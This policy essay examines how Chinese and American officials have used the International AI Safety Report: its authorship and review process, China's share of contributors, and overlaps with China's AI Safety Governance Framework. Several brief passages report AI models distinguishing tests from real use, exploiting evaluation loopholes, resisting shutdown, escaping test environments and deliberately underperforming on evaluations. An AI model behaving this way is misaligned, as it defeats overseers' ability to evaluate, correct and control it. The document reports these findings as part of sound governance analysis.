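# The standing of the International AI Safety Report with Chinese and American officials

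## What the Report is and what official standing means

The International AI Safety Report synthesizes published research on what advanced AI systems can do, the risks they pose and the techniques for managing those risks. The UK government commissioned it after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Two full editions have appeared, in January 2025 and February 2026. Governments nominated experts to comment on the drafts. China did so for both editions, but the United States did so only for the first.

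Common technical ground means findings of fact that the Chinese and American governments both accept as a starting point for negotiation, whatever their policies. If the two governments had to talk about an AI system that its operators could no longer control, or about a group using AI to work on a biological weapon, they would probably disagree about what to do. They would get further if they did not also have to argue about what AI systems can do. Whether the Report could supply this common ground depends partly on its content and partly on what officials in each capital have done with it.

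### From Bletchley to the second edition

At Bletchley, 30 nations agreed to support an independent international report on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at the time. As host, the UK chose Bengio to lead it. The secretariat, which organises the work, sits mainly in the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), with a smaller team at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal where Bengio works. This arrangement was temporary, as the UK government promised to keep providing the secretariat only until the participating countries found "a suitable long-term international home" (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025, the government's web page for the first edition). In August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, had remarked on the project's narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short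 initial mandate, which was then close to running out.

The series continued beyond that mandate. An interim report came out in May 2024, in time for the AI summit in Seoul, and the first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) puts the number of contributing experts at 96, which the UK government's page rounds up to 100. Mila's announcement, *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the inspiration. However, government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas the AI report's writers had full discretion over their text. Governments and international bodies nominated 33 of the 96 experts, although Mila's announcement gives the impression that they nominated all of them. Those 33 make up the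 Expert Advisory Panel, with one each from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations.

An annual report on AI dates quickly, and the first edition was out of date in one respect when it was published. It covered evidence only up to 5 December 2024. Between then and publication, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, including what Bengio called a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test, which he had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note at the front asking readers to read the risk assessments knowing that AI had gained capabilities since they were written.

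Shorter supplements called Key Updates were introduced because the field was moving too fast for a single annual report, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The first, on 15 October 2025, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the AI Impact Summit in India, and draws on evidence published before December 2025.

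As of early October 2026, neither Bengio's office nor the UK government appears to have announced a third edition or another Key Update. The earlier reports all came out in time for a summit in the series that began at Bletchley. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists the next summit for 21 and 22 June 2027 in Geneva. If the pattern holds, a third edition would come out in the first half of 2027, but that is a guess.

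### What an official could have cited in January 2025

Both editions cover general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This includes both models, which are the trained mathematical cores, such as GPT-4, and systems, which are products built around one or more models, such as the ChatGPT app. The first edition leaves out "narrow" AI trained for a single job, along with military applications such as lethal autonomous weapons, on the grounds that other forums deal with them. This is a large omission for talks between two nuclear-armed rivals. The Report also recommends no policies, which makes it easier for a government to accept and leaves the bargaining to the negotiators.

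An official in Beijing or Washington who opened the first edition in January 2025 would have found the following.

The writers led by Bengio agreed that capabilities had risen fast but disagreed about whether further progress would be slow, extremely rapid or something in between. They estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, some models at the end of 2026 would use roughly 100 times the training compute of the largest models of 2023, rising to 10,000 times by 2030. Companies were investing in agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little or no human oversight, though most were not yet reliable enough for widespread use. A year later, in the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up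 from under ten minutes. Leading systems still failed at some simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture.

**Cyber misuse.** The first edition reported that AI systems could handle hacking tasks of low and medium complexity, and that state-sponsored groups were exploring AI as a way to survey their targets. Researchers had built systems that found and exploited some software vulnerabilities on their own. With human help, one had discovered a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. It was unclear whether these capabilities favoured attackers or defenders. The 2026 edition left that question open but reported that criminal and state-associated groups were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations. It also reported that an agent in one competition had identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

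Some AI systems could give instructions and troubleshooting help for reproducing known biological and chemical weapons. In experiments, one system sometimes drew up better plans for producing a biological weapon than human experts with internet access did, and its developer raised its own risk rating from "low" to "medium". Real attempts still required substantial resources and expertise. The report acknowledged that a full assessment was difficult because much of the relevant research is classified, so a government may hold better evidence than the scientists and be unable to show it to the other side. The concern had grown by the 2026 edition. Several developers had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

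The experts disagreed most about **loss of control**, meaning hypothetical scenarios in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They broadly agreed that the systems of January 2025 lacked the capabilities for this. Some experts thought it implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues again judged that current systems lacked these capabilities, but added that it had become more common for models to tell tests apart from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Bengio, the Report's Chair, told the news site Transformer that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

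Neither the first edition nor the second gives an agreed probability of losing control. Both delegations could still have taken from the first edition its definition, its statement about the systems of the time, and a fair account of the disagreement, which could be enough to begin a conversation.

Some developers release open-weight models, which let anyone download the weights, the learned numerical settings that determine how a model behaves. The first edition says this helps research and lets outsiders find flaws, but that nobody can recall or reliably update the copies once they are released. It reports a high-level consensus that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to or subtracts from the danger that existing alternatives already pose. The 2026 edition repeats that released weights cannot be recalled, and stresses that users can remove safeguards more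 easily and run the models where no one is monitoring them.

The Report calls the problem of whether to act before the evidence is clear the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave a society exposed because some risks grow suddenly. Cheating on coursework with AI, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year. By the second edition, the dilemma was sharper because reliable testing before release had become harder, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed.

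The first edition also says that governments may invest less in managing risk where they see a trade-off with international competition. This describes the situation of the United States and China, though the passage names neither. The report adds that mechanisms built into computer hardware might one day help verify international agreements, but that reliable ones did not yet exist. Someone preparing for talks in early 2025 could have found a usable account of the dangers in it, but very little on how to check whether the other side was keeping a promise.

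### The narrower scope of 2026

Bengio and colleagues confined the second edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the first edition covers. They also removed the 2025 sections on the global divide in AI research and the concentration of the market in a few companies. Bengio writes in his foreword that they limited the scope because rigorous analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and because a narrower text would complement the work of the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

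The change probably helps a negotiation about serious accidents or misuse, since the remaining material is closer to what two security-minded delegations would want to discuss. But a government whose main interest in AI diplomacy is access to the technology and a fair share of its benefits will find less of its agenda in the 2026 edition than in the first.

### Five things a government can do with such a report

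Scientific quality does not give a document official standing. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026, Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. The Report leans towards scientific independence. Bengio stressed that the UK government had agreed that the writers should have complete independence, and both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

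Support from governments therefore has to show itself in what officials do. Official standing, in this sense, is a matter of degree, and it helps to separate five acts that press releases tend to run together:

1. **Name an expert.** Australia named Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, to the Expert Advisory Panel for the 2026 edition.
2. **Comment on drafts.** The panel read a consolidated draft of the 2026 edition and gave what the contributors' page calls "technical feedback only".
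3. **Appear as a supporter.** The October 2025 release that PR Newswire carried describes the Report as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations".
4. **Cite the findings in its own documents.** The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026*, a page on its industry department's website, summarises them for Australian readers.
5. **Rely on the findings in negotiation.** Two delegations might both accept the 2026 edition's account of loss of control as fact and go on to argue about what to do.

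The first three commit a government to very little. Naming a nominee to the panel does not bind a government to anything the writers conclude, and commenting commits it only slightly more. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) says that contributors are to work towards consensus and that the text can note dissenting views where differences persist. A nominee who let a finding pass without recorded dissent may have agreed with it, had no instructions, or thought the matter not worth disputing.

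Appearing on a list of supporters can be weaker still, because the Report's publishers choose the wording, and it changes. In October 2025 they described the countries themselves as the backers. The February 2026 release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), instead names an advisory panel "with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations", which is a more modest and more accurate claim. A signed foreword counts for more. Ministers from France and the UK wrote one for the first edition, and ministers from the UK and India each wrote one for the second.

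Citation is the first act that shows what a government thinks of the Report's content. When officials put a finding into a strategy, a regulation or a speech, they take some responsibility for it, and their counterparts abroad can quote it back to them. But a ministry can cite one paragraph and ignore the rest, and it can stop citing the Report when the politics change.

Two governments can rely on a report in negotiation only if both accept the same findings at the same time, and no publicly known negotiation has used the Report this way. The best-known precedent is the 1958 Conference of Experts in Geneva, where Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met to establish how nuclear tests could be detected. The test-ban talks began from their agreed findings, and this use of findings is the standard for judging what Chinese and American officials have done with the Report.

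## Who writes and reviews the Report, and how far China takes part

China's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel reviews the Report in draft, along with dozens of others, but cannot veto any of it. Only one of the Report's writers is at a mainland Chinese organisation. It would be accurate to tell a Chinese negotiator that China took part in producing the findings, but its part was small and did not commit Beijing to anything.

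### From early drafts to the final wording

In February 2024, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out principles and procedures for the interim report and the first full edition. Under these rules, the Chair has final say over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including its wording. He also appoints the senior advisers, mostly academics, who guide and advise the writers. The secretariat recruits the writers on his behalf, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. Writers must say where experts agree and present disagreements objectively. Because the field moves quickly, they may use research that has not been peer reviewed, but only if it is of high quality.

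The 2026 edition had 33 writers, made up of two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads, four core writers and a wider group of 24. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, 24 senior advisers, and representatives of 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations. About 70 other people reviewed material informally. The writers and the Chair considered all these comments and took them up "where appropriate", so the decision stayed with them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reviewed the draft but, like governments, could not insist on changes.

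The 2024 procedures are most detailed on disagreements within the panel. The panel should meet at least twice for each report, with Bengio presiding. He and the secretariat first try to bring the members to a consensus on the draft. If that fails, Bengio decides. The members then receive a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. A nominee can therefore record an objection but, unlike a government delegate to the IPCC, cannot block a sentence.

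The UK government wrote these procedures for the first report only and meant to review them before any later one. In July 2025, with the second edition under way, it was still publishing them as the basis for the panel's work.

This arrangement has a diplomatic drawback. If China's delegates had approved each line, Beijing would find it awkward to disown a finding later. But if some 30 governments had needed to approve the text, it would probably have come out later and contained less, and AI moves faster than climate science. Bengio and the UK government chose speed and independence over the political commitment that comes with approval.

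### What a nomination commits a government to

The panel gives only technical feedback, and the Report's disclaimers cover its members as individuals as well as their governments. In the 2025 edition, Bengio states that the text does not represent the views of the Chair or of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups. The 2026 edition weakens this to "does not necessarily represent". Under either wording, being listed as a contributor does not show that someone agrees with a given finding, let alone that their government does.

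According to the UK government's membership list of July 2025, nominees "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". This does not oblige ministries to read or use the findings. Some nominees also bring in other experts from their countries. Ciarán Seoighe, whom Ireland nominated for the first edition, described his role as a conduit for the country's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025).

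Governments have also nominated very different kinds of people. For the 2025 edition, France nominated its national coordinator for AI, Singapore an official from its media and technology regulator, and Japan a Sony executive, while China and Brazil nominated professors. An official's comments on a draft may well reflect a ministry's view, while a professor's may be purely personal, and readers can't tell which from the contributors' page.

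Publicity for the Report has blurred the distinction between its writers and reviewers from the start. The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, which announced the panel in February 2024, quoted Bengio as saying that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration "will all have a hand in its writing". In practice, most of them supplied a reviewer. The government's page for the interim report described the panel as having overseen the work, which is hard to reconcile with the Chair's power to overrule it. Even the more careful release that PR Newswire carried for the 2026 edition describes the Report as "backed by" the panel. *International AI Safety Report published*, a note on the same edition by the British law firm Wiggin, attributes the Report to the panel, confusing its reviewers with its writers.

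It would be plainly wrong to write that China, or any other country, cosigned the findings. In *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, published in the state newspaper China Daily, Xu (2026) made the milder claim that more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, had "nominated or supported" the experts. This is nearly right, although governments and international bodies nominated only 32 of the people named in the 2026 edition. An official can safely say that China nominated an expert to the panel that commented on the drafts.

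Even having a nominee has some value, because it gives a government a way to object before publication. It would look odd if that government later dismissed the Report as prepared without its knowledge, though a government can ignore the inconsistency.

### Counting the Chinese contributors

The count below goes by the institution printed next to each name, since the contributors' pages do not give nationalities. It covers people at institutions in mainland China and treats Hong Kong separately. The same four people appear in both editions:

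- **Yi Zeng**, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is China's nominee to the panel.
- **Andrew Yao**, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is a senior adviser.
- **Ya-Qin Zhang**, also at Tsinghua, is a senior adviser too.
- **Kwan Yee Ng**, of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, is a writer.

| Role | 2025 edition: mainland China / total | 2026 edition: mainland China / total |
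|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Writers, including leads | 1 / 30 | 1 / 33 |
| Advisers to the Chair | no such role | 0 / 2 |
| Senior advisers | 2 / 32 | 2 / 24 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 1 / 33 | 1 / 32 |
| **All named experts** | **4 / 96 (4.2%)** | **4 / 92 (4.3%)** |
| Company reviewers | 1 / 14 | 0 / 18 |

For the 2026 edition, the publishers cite over 100 experts, presumably counting some of the reviewers as well as the 92 named contributors.

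Counting Hong Kong as part of China raises the 2025 figure to 5 of 96, or 5.2%, because one of the writers, Leila Khalatbari, worked at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The count leaves out Pascale Fung, a senior adviser with an earlier academic career in Hong Kong, because the page mentions only her later move to Meta. Nobody in the 2026 edition has a Hong Kong affiliation, so its figure stays at 4 of 92. On this count, China's contribution shrank slightly between the two editions.

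The bigger loss of Chinese participation was among companies. Zhipu.ai, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, was one of 14 companies that reviewed the 2025 edition. The 2026 list grew to 18, adding OpenAI and two South Korean developers, LG AI Research and Naver, but it includes no company from mainland China. The contributors' page gives no reason, so Zhipu may have declined, or the secretariat may not have asked. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models the 2026 edition discusses at some length, are not listed as reviewers of either edition. Developers know things about how they test and safeguard their models that a professor at Tsinghua may not, and in 2026 the writers had comments from American, European and South Korean companies but none from Chinese companies.

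Of the four individuals, only Ng drafts any of the text. Yao and Zhang, as senior advisers, can guide the writers and comment on the consolidated draft. The Chair chose Ng, Yao and Zhang without needing Beijing's agreement. Zeng is the only one the Chinese government nominated. In the 2025 edition, the secretariat also thanks Concordia AI, as an organisation, for support, comments and feedback.

### Yi Zeng

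Zeng was almost certainly China's nominee for both editions. The 2026 edition lists the countries on the panel without naming their nominees, but its author list groups the panel's 32 members in alphabetical order, with Zeng just ahead of Liming Zhu, Australia's nominee. The UK government also still listed Zeng for China in July 2025. Australia and the OECD each changed their nominees between the two editions.

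Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, China's main state research organisation. *Yi Zeng*, a profile from his own Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab, lists him as the lab's director and as founding director of the institute's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. He also holds professorships in the School of Future Technology and the School of Humanities at the academy's university. His work on both building AI and its ethics makes him a natural choice for a panel of this kind.

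His access to the people who decide China's AI policy is much less clear. He holds research posts in the state system, where reports on scientific questions can be passed up to officials. These posts do not show that he briefs ministers or Communist Party leaders, that he gave them the Report's drafts, or that anyone told him what to say about those drafts.

The UK's nominee, Chris Johnson, is chief scientific adviser in the department that publishes the Report, so its findings reach a ministry as soon as he reads them. Zeng is a professor, so the findings take at least one more step to reach a ministry, and that step happens out of public view. This distance may have suited the Chinese government, which could follow the project closely and, if a finding later became inconvenient, say that Zeng had commented as a scientist. It may also have suited the writers, who probably got franker scientific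 comments than a foreign ministry would have cleared. A negotiator can infer very little from Zeng's membership about whether Beijing accepts the Report's account of, for example, loss of control.

### Four percent of the experts, a quarter of the models

China's share of the Report's contributors is far below its share of notable AI models. The 2026 edition reports that 24.2% of the notable models developed in 2024 came from China and 64.5% from the United States. It gives the rest of the world 12.3%, which brings the total to 101%. If the Chinese and American figures are right, the figure for the rest of the world should be 11.3%. China Daily quoted the Chinese figure accurately. A model counts as notable if the research organisation Epoch AI finds that it meets at least one of several criteria, such as state-of-the-art results, more than 1,000 citations, more than a million monthly users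 or a training cost above $1 million.

Four of the 92 named experts in the 2026 edition worked in China, whereas about 22 would have been needed to match China's 24.2% share of models. Part of the gap comes from the panel, where each country has one seat regardless of the size of its AI industry. Outside the panel, China had 3 of the remaining 60 people, or 5%. About 20 of those 60 worked at American institutions. That is a third of the group, or around half of what would match the American share of models. By this measure, both countries were underrepresented relative to their output, but China's shortfall was much larger.

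A country's share of models is an imperfect measure, because a report on risks needs people who study risks, and they do not necessarily live where companies train the most models. The figure is also for 2024 and is out of date. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, attributes 1.15 billion of the 2.04 billion downloads it had tracked by March 2026 to China, or about 56%, and 723 million to the United States. A year earlier, China had 97 million and the United States had 177 million. By February 2026, Chinese models were also the basis for 70% of new adaptations, the versions that other developers make from an existing model. These numbers overstate China's position because they leave out closed models, which nobody can download and which include most of the leading American ones. The International AI Safety Report warns that nobody can recall an open-weight model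 after release. Chinese companies now supply many of the models this warning covers, but none of those companies reviewed the Report.

Other bodies have a larger share of Chinese members. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a document on priorities for AI safety research, lists a planning committee of eight, two of whom, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang, are from Tsinghua. Bengio also sat on that committee, which was one-quarter Chinese, though eight seats are easier to balance than 92. The UN Scientific Panel's members were chosen partly for geographical balance, and two of the 40 (5%) are Chinese, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The Report's 4% is low, but close to the UN panel's share, even though the two groups were chosen in quite different ways.

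### Is it a Western report?

A Chinese official who wanted to dismiss the Report as a Western product could cite plenty of evidence. The UK government commissioned it and chose the Chair. The British Crown owns both editions, and each carries a serial number from a British ministry. Of the 14 secretariat staff named in 2026, nine worked at UK AISI, which is part of the British government, and the other five at Mila, Bengio's institute. The 33 writers all appear to work at North American or European organisations, except for Ng and two people who list themselves as independent. The senior advisers are a little more varied, with four of the 24 at universities in Brazil, Chile and China.

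The Crown owns the text but releases it under an open licence, so a Chinese ministry could translate and republish it without asking the UK government. The UK and China each have one seat on the panel, and the UK's nominee has no more power over the wording than Zeng, China's nominee. The UK government agreed not to interfere with the writing, and no evidence has emerged that it did.

Independence from the British government does not make the group representative. The UK picked Bengio, and Bengio has the final say on who writes. Even if both choices were made honestly, they could produce a team that knows the debates in Oxford, Berkeley and Montreal far better than those in Beijing. The evidence is also weighted towards the West. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed on how common different risks are across the world, especially in rapidly digitising parts of Asia,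 Africa and Latin America.

The best test is what the Report says about China, and the results are mixed. It covers Chinese models fully and does not belittle Chinese technology. The 2026 edition gives twelve examples of general-purpose language systems, and five are Chinese: DeepSeek-V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and Zhipu's GLM-4.5. The Report calls Chinese developers "particularly important providers of open-weight models". It says that DeepSeek's R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks in January 2025, and that by August 2025 a Qwen model ranked first among open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking. It also puts the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

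Chinese safety practice gets much less space. Bengio and colleagues list China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a set of official guidelines from 2025, alongside the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the G7's reporting framework, as signs of a more structured approach to risk. They also mention safety pledges by 17 Chinese companies, which an industry alliance published in December 2024 and updated in 2025. The framework and the pledges each get about a sentence of description. A table several pages long sets out the safety frameworks of twelve companies, with the risks each framework covers and what the company promises to do at each level of danger. None of these companies is Chinese; they come from the United States, the UK, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

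This is partly reasonable, because the table covers frameworks published by companies that signed a particular set of commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and the writers can only summarise what a company has published. As a result, though, an American official can look up what OpenAI has promised to do if a model reaches a critical level of danger, but not the equivalent for DeepSeek or Alibaba. In talks about a dangerous system, both delegations would want that information about the other side's companies.

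The charge of Western authorship is therefore accurate about who runs and writes the Report, but it is a weaker objection to the findings, which cover Chinese models thoroughly and were reviewed by Chinese scientists of some standing. The Report's thin coverage of Chinese safety practice would be fairly easy to improve. Under the 2024 procedures Bengio can appoint whichever writers he likes, so he could bring in two or three more from Chinese institutions for a third edition without any government's consent. The secretariat could also send the draft to DeepSeek and Alibaba, though they might decline.

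## How Chinese officials have treated the Report

No Chinese state document appears to cite either edition of the Report. Ministries publish a great deal that gets little attention abroad, so a mention in a briefing or a technical annex could have gone unnoticed. But nobody seems to have pointed to one in the best-known Chinese statements on AI since January 2025. The Chinese people who discuss the Report by name are a retired vice minister, a newspaper reporter and some academics. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), for example, is by two research assistants at Fudan University in Shanghai.

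Over the same period, Chinese leaders and regulators have begun to describe several of the same dangers as the Report, sometimes in similar words. If an American negotiator opened by quoting the 2026 edition, the quotation would describe risks that Beijing has publicly acknowledged, even though it has not publicly endorsed the text.

### Official documents since January 2025

On 26 July 2025, six months after the first edition came out, China released its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), on international cooperation, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. This was an obvious occasion to mention the Report. Most of the plan's thirteen points concern development, such as data centres, energy, industry and help for poorer countries. The tenth, on safety, calls for timely risk assessment, a testing system, and shared information about threats. It mentions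 "misuse and abuse" but none of the specific dangers in the 2025 edition, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

The plan does not mention the Report, although it was finished and the Chinese government's own nominee had reviewed it. The plan's eleventh point makes the United Nations the "main channel" and backs an early start for the UN Scientific Panel, which had no members yet and had published nothing. This is only weak evidence that the government preferred the panel to the Report, because the eleventh point is about carrying out a UN agreement and would be likely to name UN bodies anyway.

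Chinese leaders have been more specific than the plan. Premier Li Qiang told the 2025 conference only that countries needed a governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". President Xi Jinping told the 2026 conference, on 17 July, that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Both quotations come from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI chose its quotations to show that China is willing to coordinate, so they are not a fair sample of what Chinese leaders say about AI.

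Xi's list of measures repeated Chinese Communist Party language that was more than a year old. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the official summary called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response".

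The table sorts the main texts by their relation to the Report. "Similar risks" means a text covers some of the same dangers but is not known to mention the Report. "No trace" means the full text neither names the Report nor sets out the particular risks it covers. The table includes three unofficial texts for comparison.

| Date | Text | Who stands behind it | Relation to the Report |
|---|---|---|---|
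| 10 February 2025 | Fu Ying's remarks in Paris | Retired vice minister | Names the 2025 edition |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA's launch proposals | Network with government support | Similar risks |
| 26 July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Foreign ministry | No trace |
| 15 September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Standards committee under the internet regulator | Similar risks |
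| 14 February 2026 | China Daily article | State newspaper | Names the 2026 edition |
| 24 February 2026 | Fudan University article | Two academics | Names the 2026 edition |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | Head of state | Similar risks (loss of control) |
| 18 July 2026 | CnAISDA's closed-door dialogue | Network with government support | Similar risks |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Standards committee under the internet regulator | Similar risks |

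None of the three texts that name the Report came from a government body. This may be partly habit, since Chinese institutions tend to trace their policies to earlier Chinese documents. China's (2025) November contribution to a UN commission on science and technology opens with the country's own Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance from the government think tank CAICT, credits four earlier CAICT publications in its foreword. So a ministry could borrow a good deal from the Report without mentioning it.

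### Comparing the AI Safety Governance Framework with the 2025 edition

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the official document most likely to have borrowed from the Report, if any did. TC260, the standards committee for cybersecurity and AI, has published three versions since September 2024. Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025, less than eight months after the first edition of the Report. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, guided the work. Contributors came from government-linked institutes, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, more directly credits the Chinese government with drafting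 the framework in collaboration with these bodies.

The framework is not binding, but Chinese regulators tend to turn such guidance into standards quickly. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for domestic use. TC260 released it during China's national cybersecurity week rather than a week later, when the UN General Assembly was meeting. Its domestic purpose makes it better evidence of what Chinese regulators worry about than a speech to foreigners would be. However, Sheehan and Singer think it does not lay the groundwork for any specific international agreement.

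Three of its risks overlap clearly with the 2025 edition.

TC260 warns that extremists and terrorists may gain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from AI systems that look up documents and use them in their answers. It proposes keeping such sensitive material out of the training data. TC260 starts from the knowledge itself, whereas the 2025 edition of the Report starts from how much a system would help someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon.

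**Loss of control.** In an appendix to version 2.0, TC260 lists human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI. It says people should keep the final say at critical stages, and developers should consider "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These are engineering requirements, whereas the 2025 edition of the Report describes scenarios and how likely experts think they are.

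**Open models.** TC260 warns that defects in a base model can spread to everything developers build on it, and that criminals will find it easier to train "malicious models". The 2025 edition contains a closely related warning about copies that nobody can recall. Sheehan and Singer call TC260's passage the first authoritative discussion of these risks in China, but they find its remedy unsatisfying because TC260 asks only for better assessment of how flaws spread.

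TC260 and the Report both use the term "loss of control", but with different meanings, so two delegations could sign a sentence about preventing it and later disagree about what they had promised. TC260 applies the term both to AI that escapes human direction and to the spread of weapons knowledge, which the 2025 edition treats as misuse. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. In general Chinese usage, according to the paper, the term covers anything that stops working according to set rules or human wishes. A chatbot that ignored its instructions would qualify, though it would fall far short of what the Report means by loss of control.

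The word for safety has the same problem. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Chinese policy thinking about "AI security" goes back to at least 2018. A Chinese official who agrees that AI *anquan* is urgent may be thinking partly of politically harmful content, which is still the main focus of China's binding AI rules.

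### Why the overlap does not prove borrowing

The timing is compatible with borrowing from the Report but does not establish it. The long discussion of catastrophic risks first appeared in version 2.0, after the first edition of the Report. But version 2.0 keeps the structure of version 1.0, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European project that follows Chinese standards. TC260 wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, and published it more than four months before the Report's first edition. The interim report of May 2024 was already available by then, so the dates do not rule out some influence.

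The two groups of writers also shared many sources. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese experts' concern about catastrophic AI risks to the late 2010s. The Ministry of Science and Technology's 2021 ethical norms already included keeping AI under human control. Chinese scientists have since built their own tests, such as SALAD-Bench, which checks whether language models help with weapons or cyberattacks. They also read the same company reports and foreign research as others in the field. Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, told China Daily that version 2.0 brought China closer to international norms and "consensus concepts" such as trustworthy AI. He was describing a general convergence, which could have happened without the Report.

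A citation of the Report would be much better evidence, as would an idea closely tied to it, such as the "evidence dilemma". Sheehan and Singer's analysis of version 2.0 mentions neither. Version 2.0 has certainly influenced the Report, since the 2026 edition cites it.

Version 3.0, from September 2026, comes closer still. According to MIRI, TC260 now lists deception and autonomous disobedience as risks of the models themselves. It also warns of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and asks whether the technology could develop beyond human control. It covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, broke out of their test environments or deliberately did badly on evaluations. The 2026 edition had raised similar concerns about evaluations seven months earlier, but TC260 could have drawn on the industry reports, and such incidents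 were by then widely known among people who followed AI news.

Where TC260 got its ideas may matter little to a negotiator. If Chinese regulators reached similar conclusions on their own, that is arguably a better basis for talks, because they would not have to defend a British-sponsored report at home.

### Fu Ying's exchange with Bengio

The best-known Chinese comment on the Report was a joke by Fu Ying. She made it on 10 February 2025, twelve days after the first edition came out, on a panel with Bengio on the fringes of the Paris summit. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that she thanked him for the "very, very long" document and said that the Chinese translation ran to around 400 pages and that she had not finished it.

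Fu, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and ambassador to the UK, no longer held office. She was an academic leading Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, so her remarks were not an official response. However, a former vice minister speaking abroad about Chinese policy is unlikely to depart far from the government's position.

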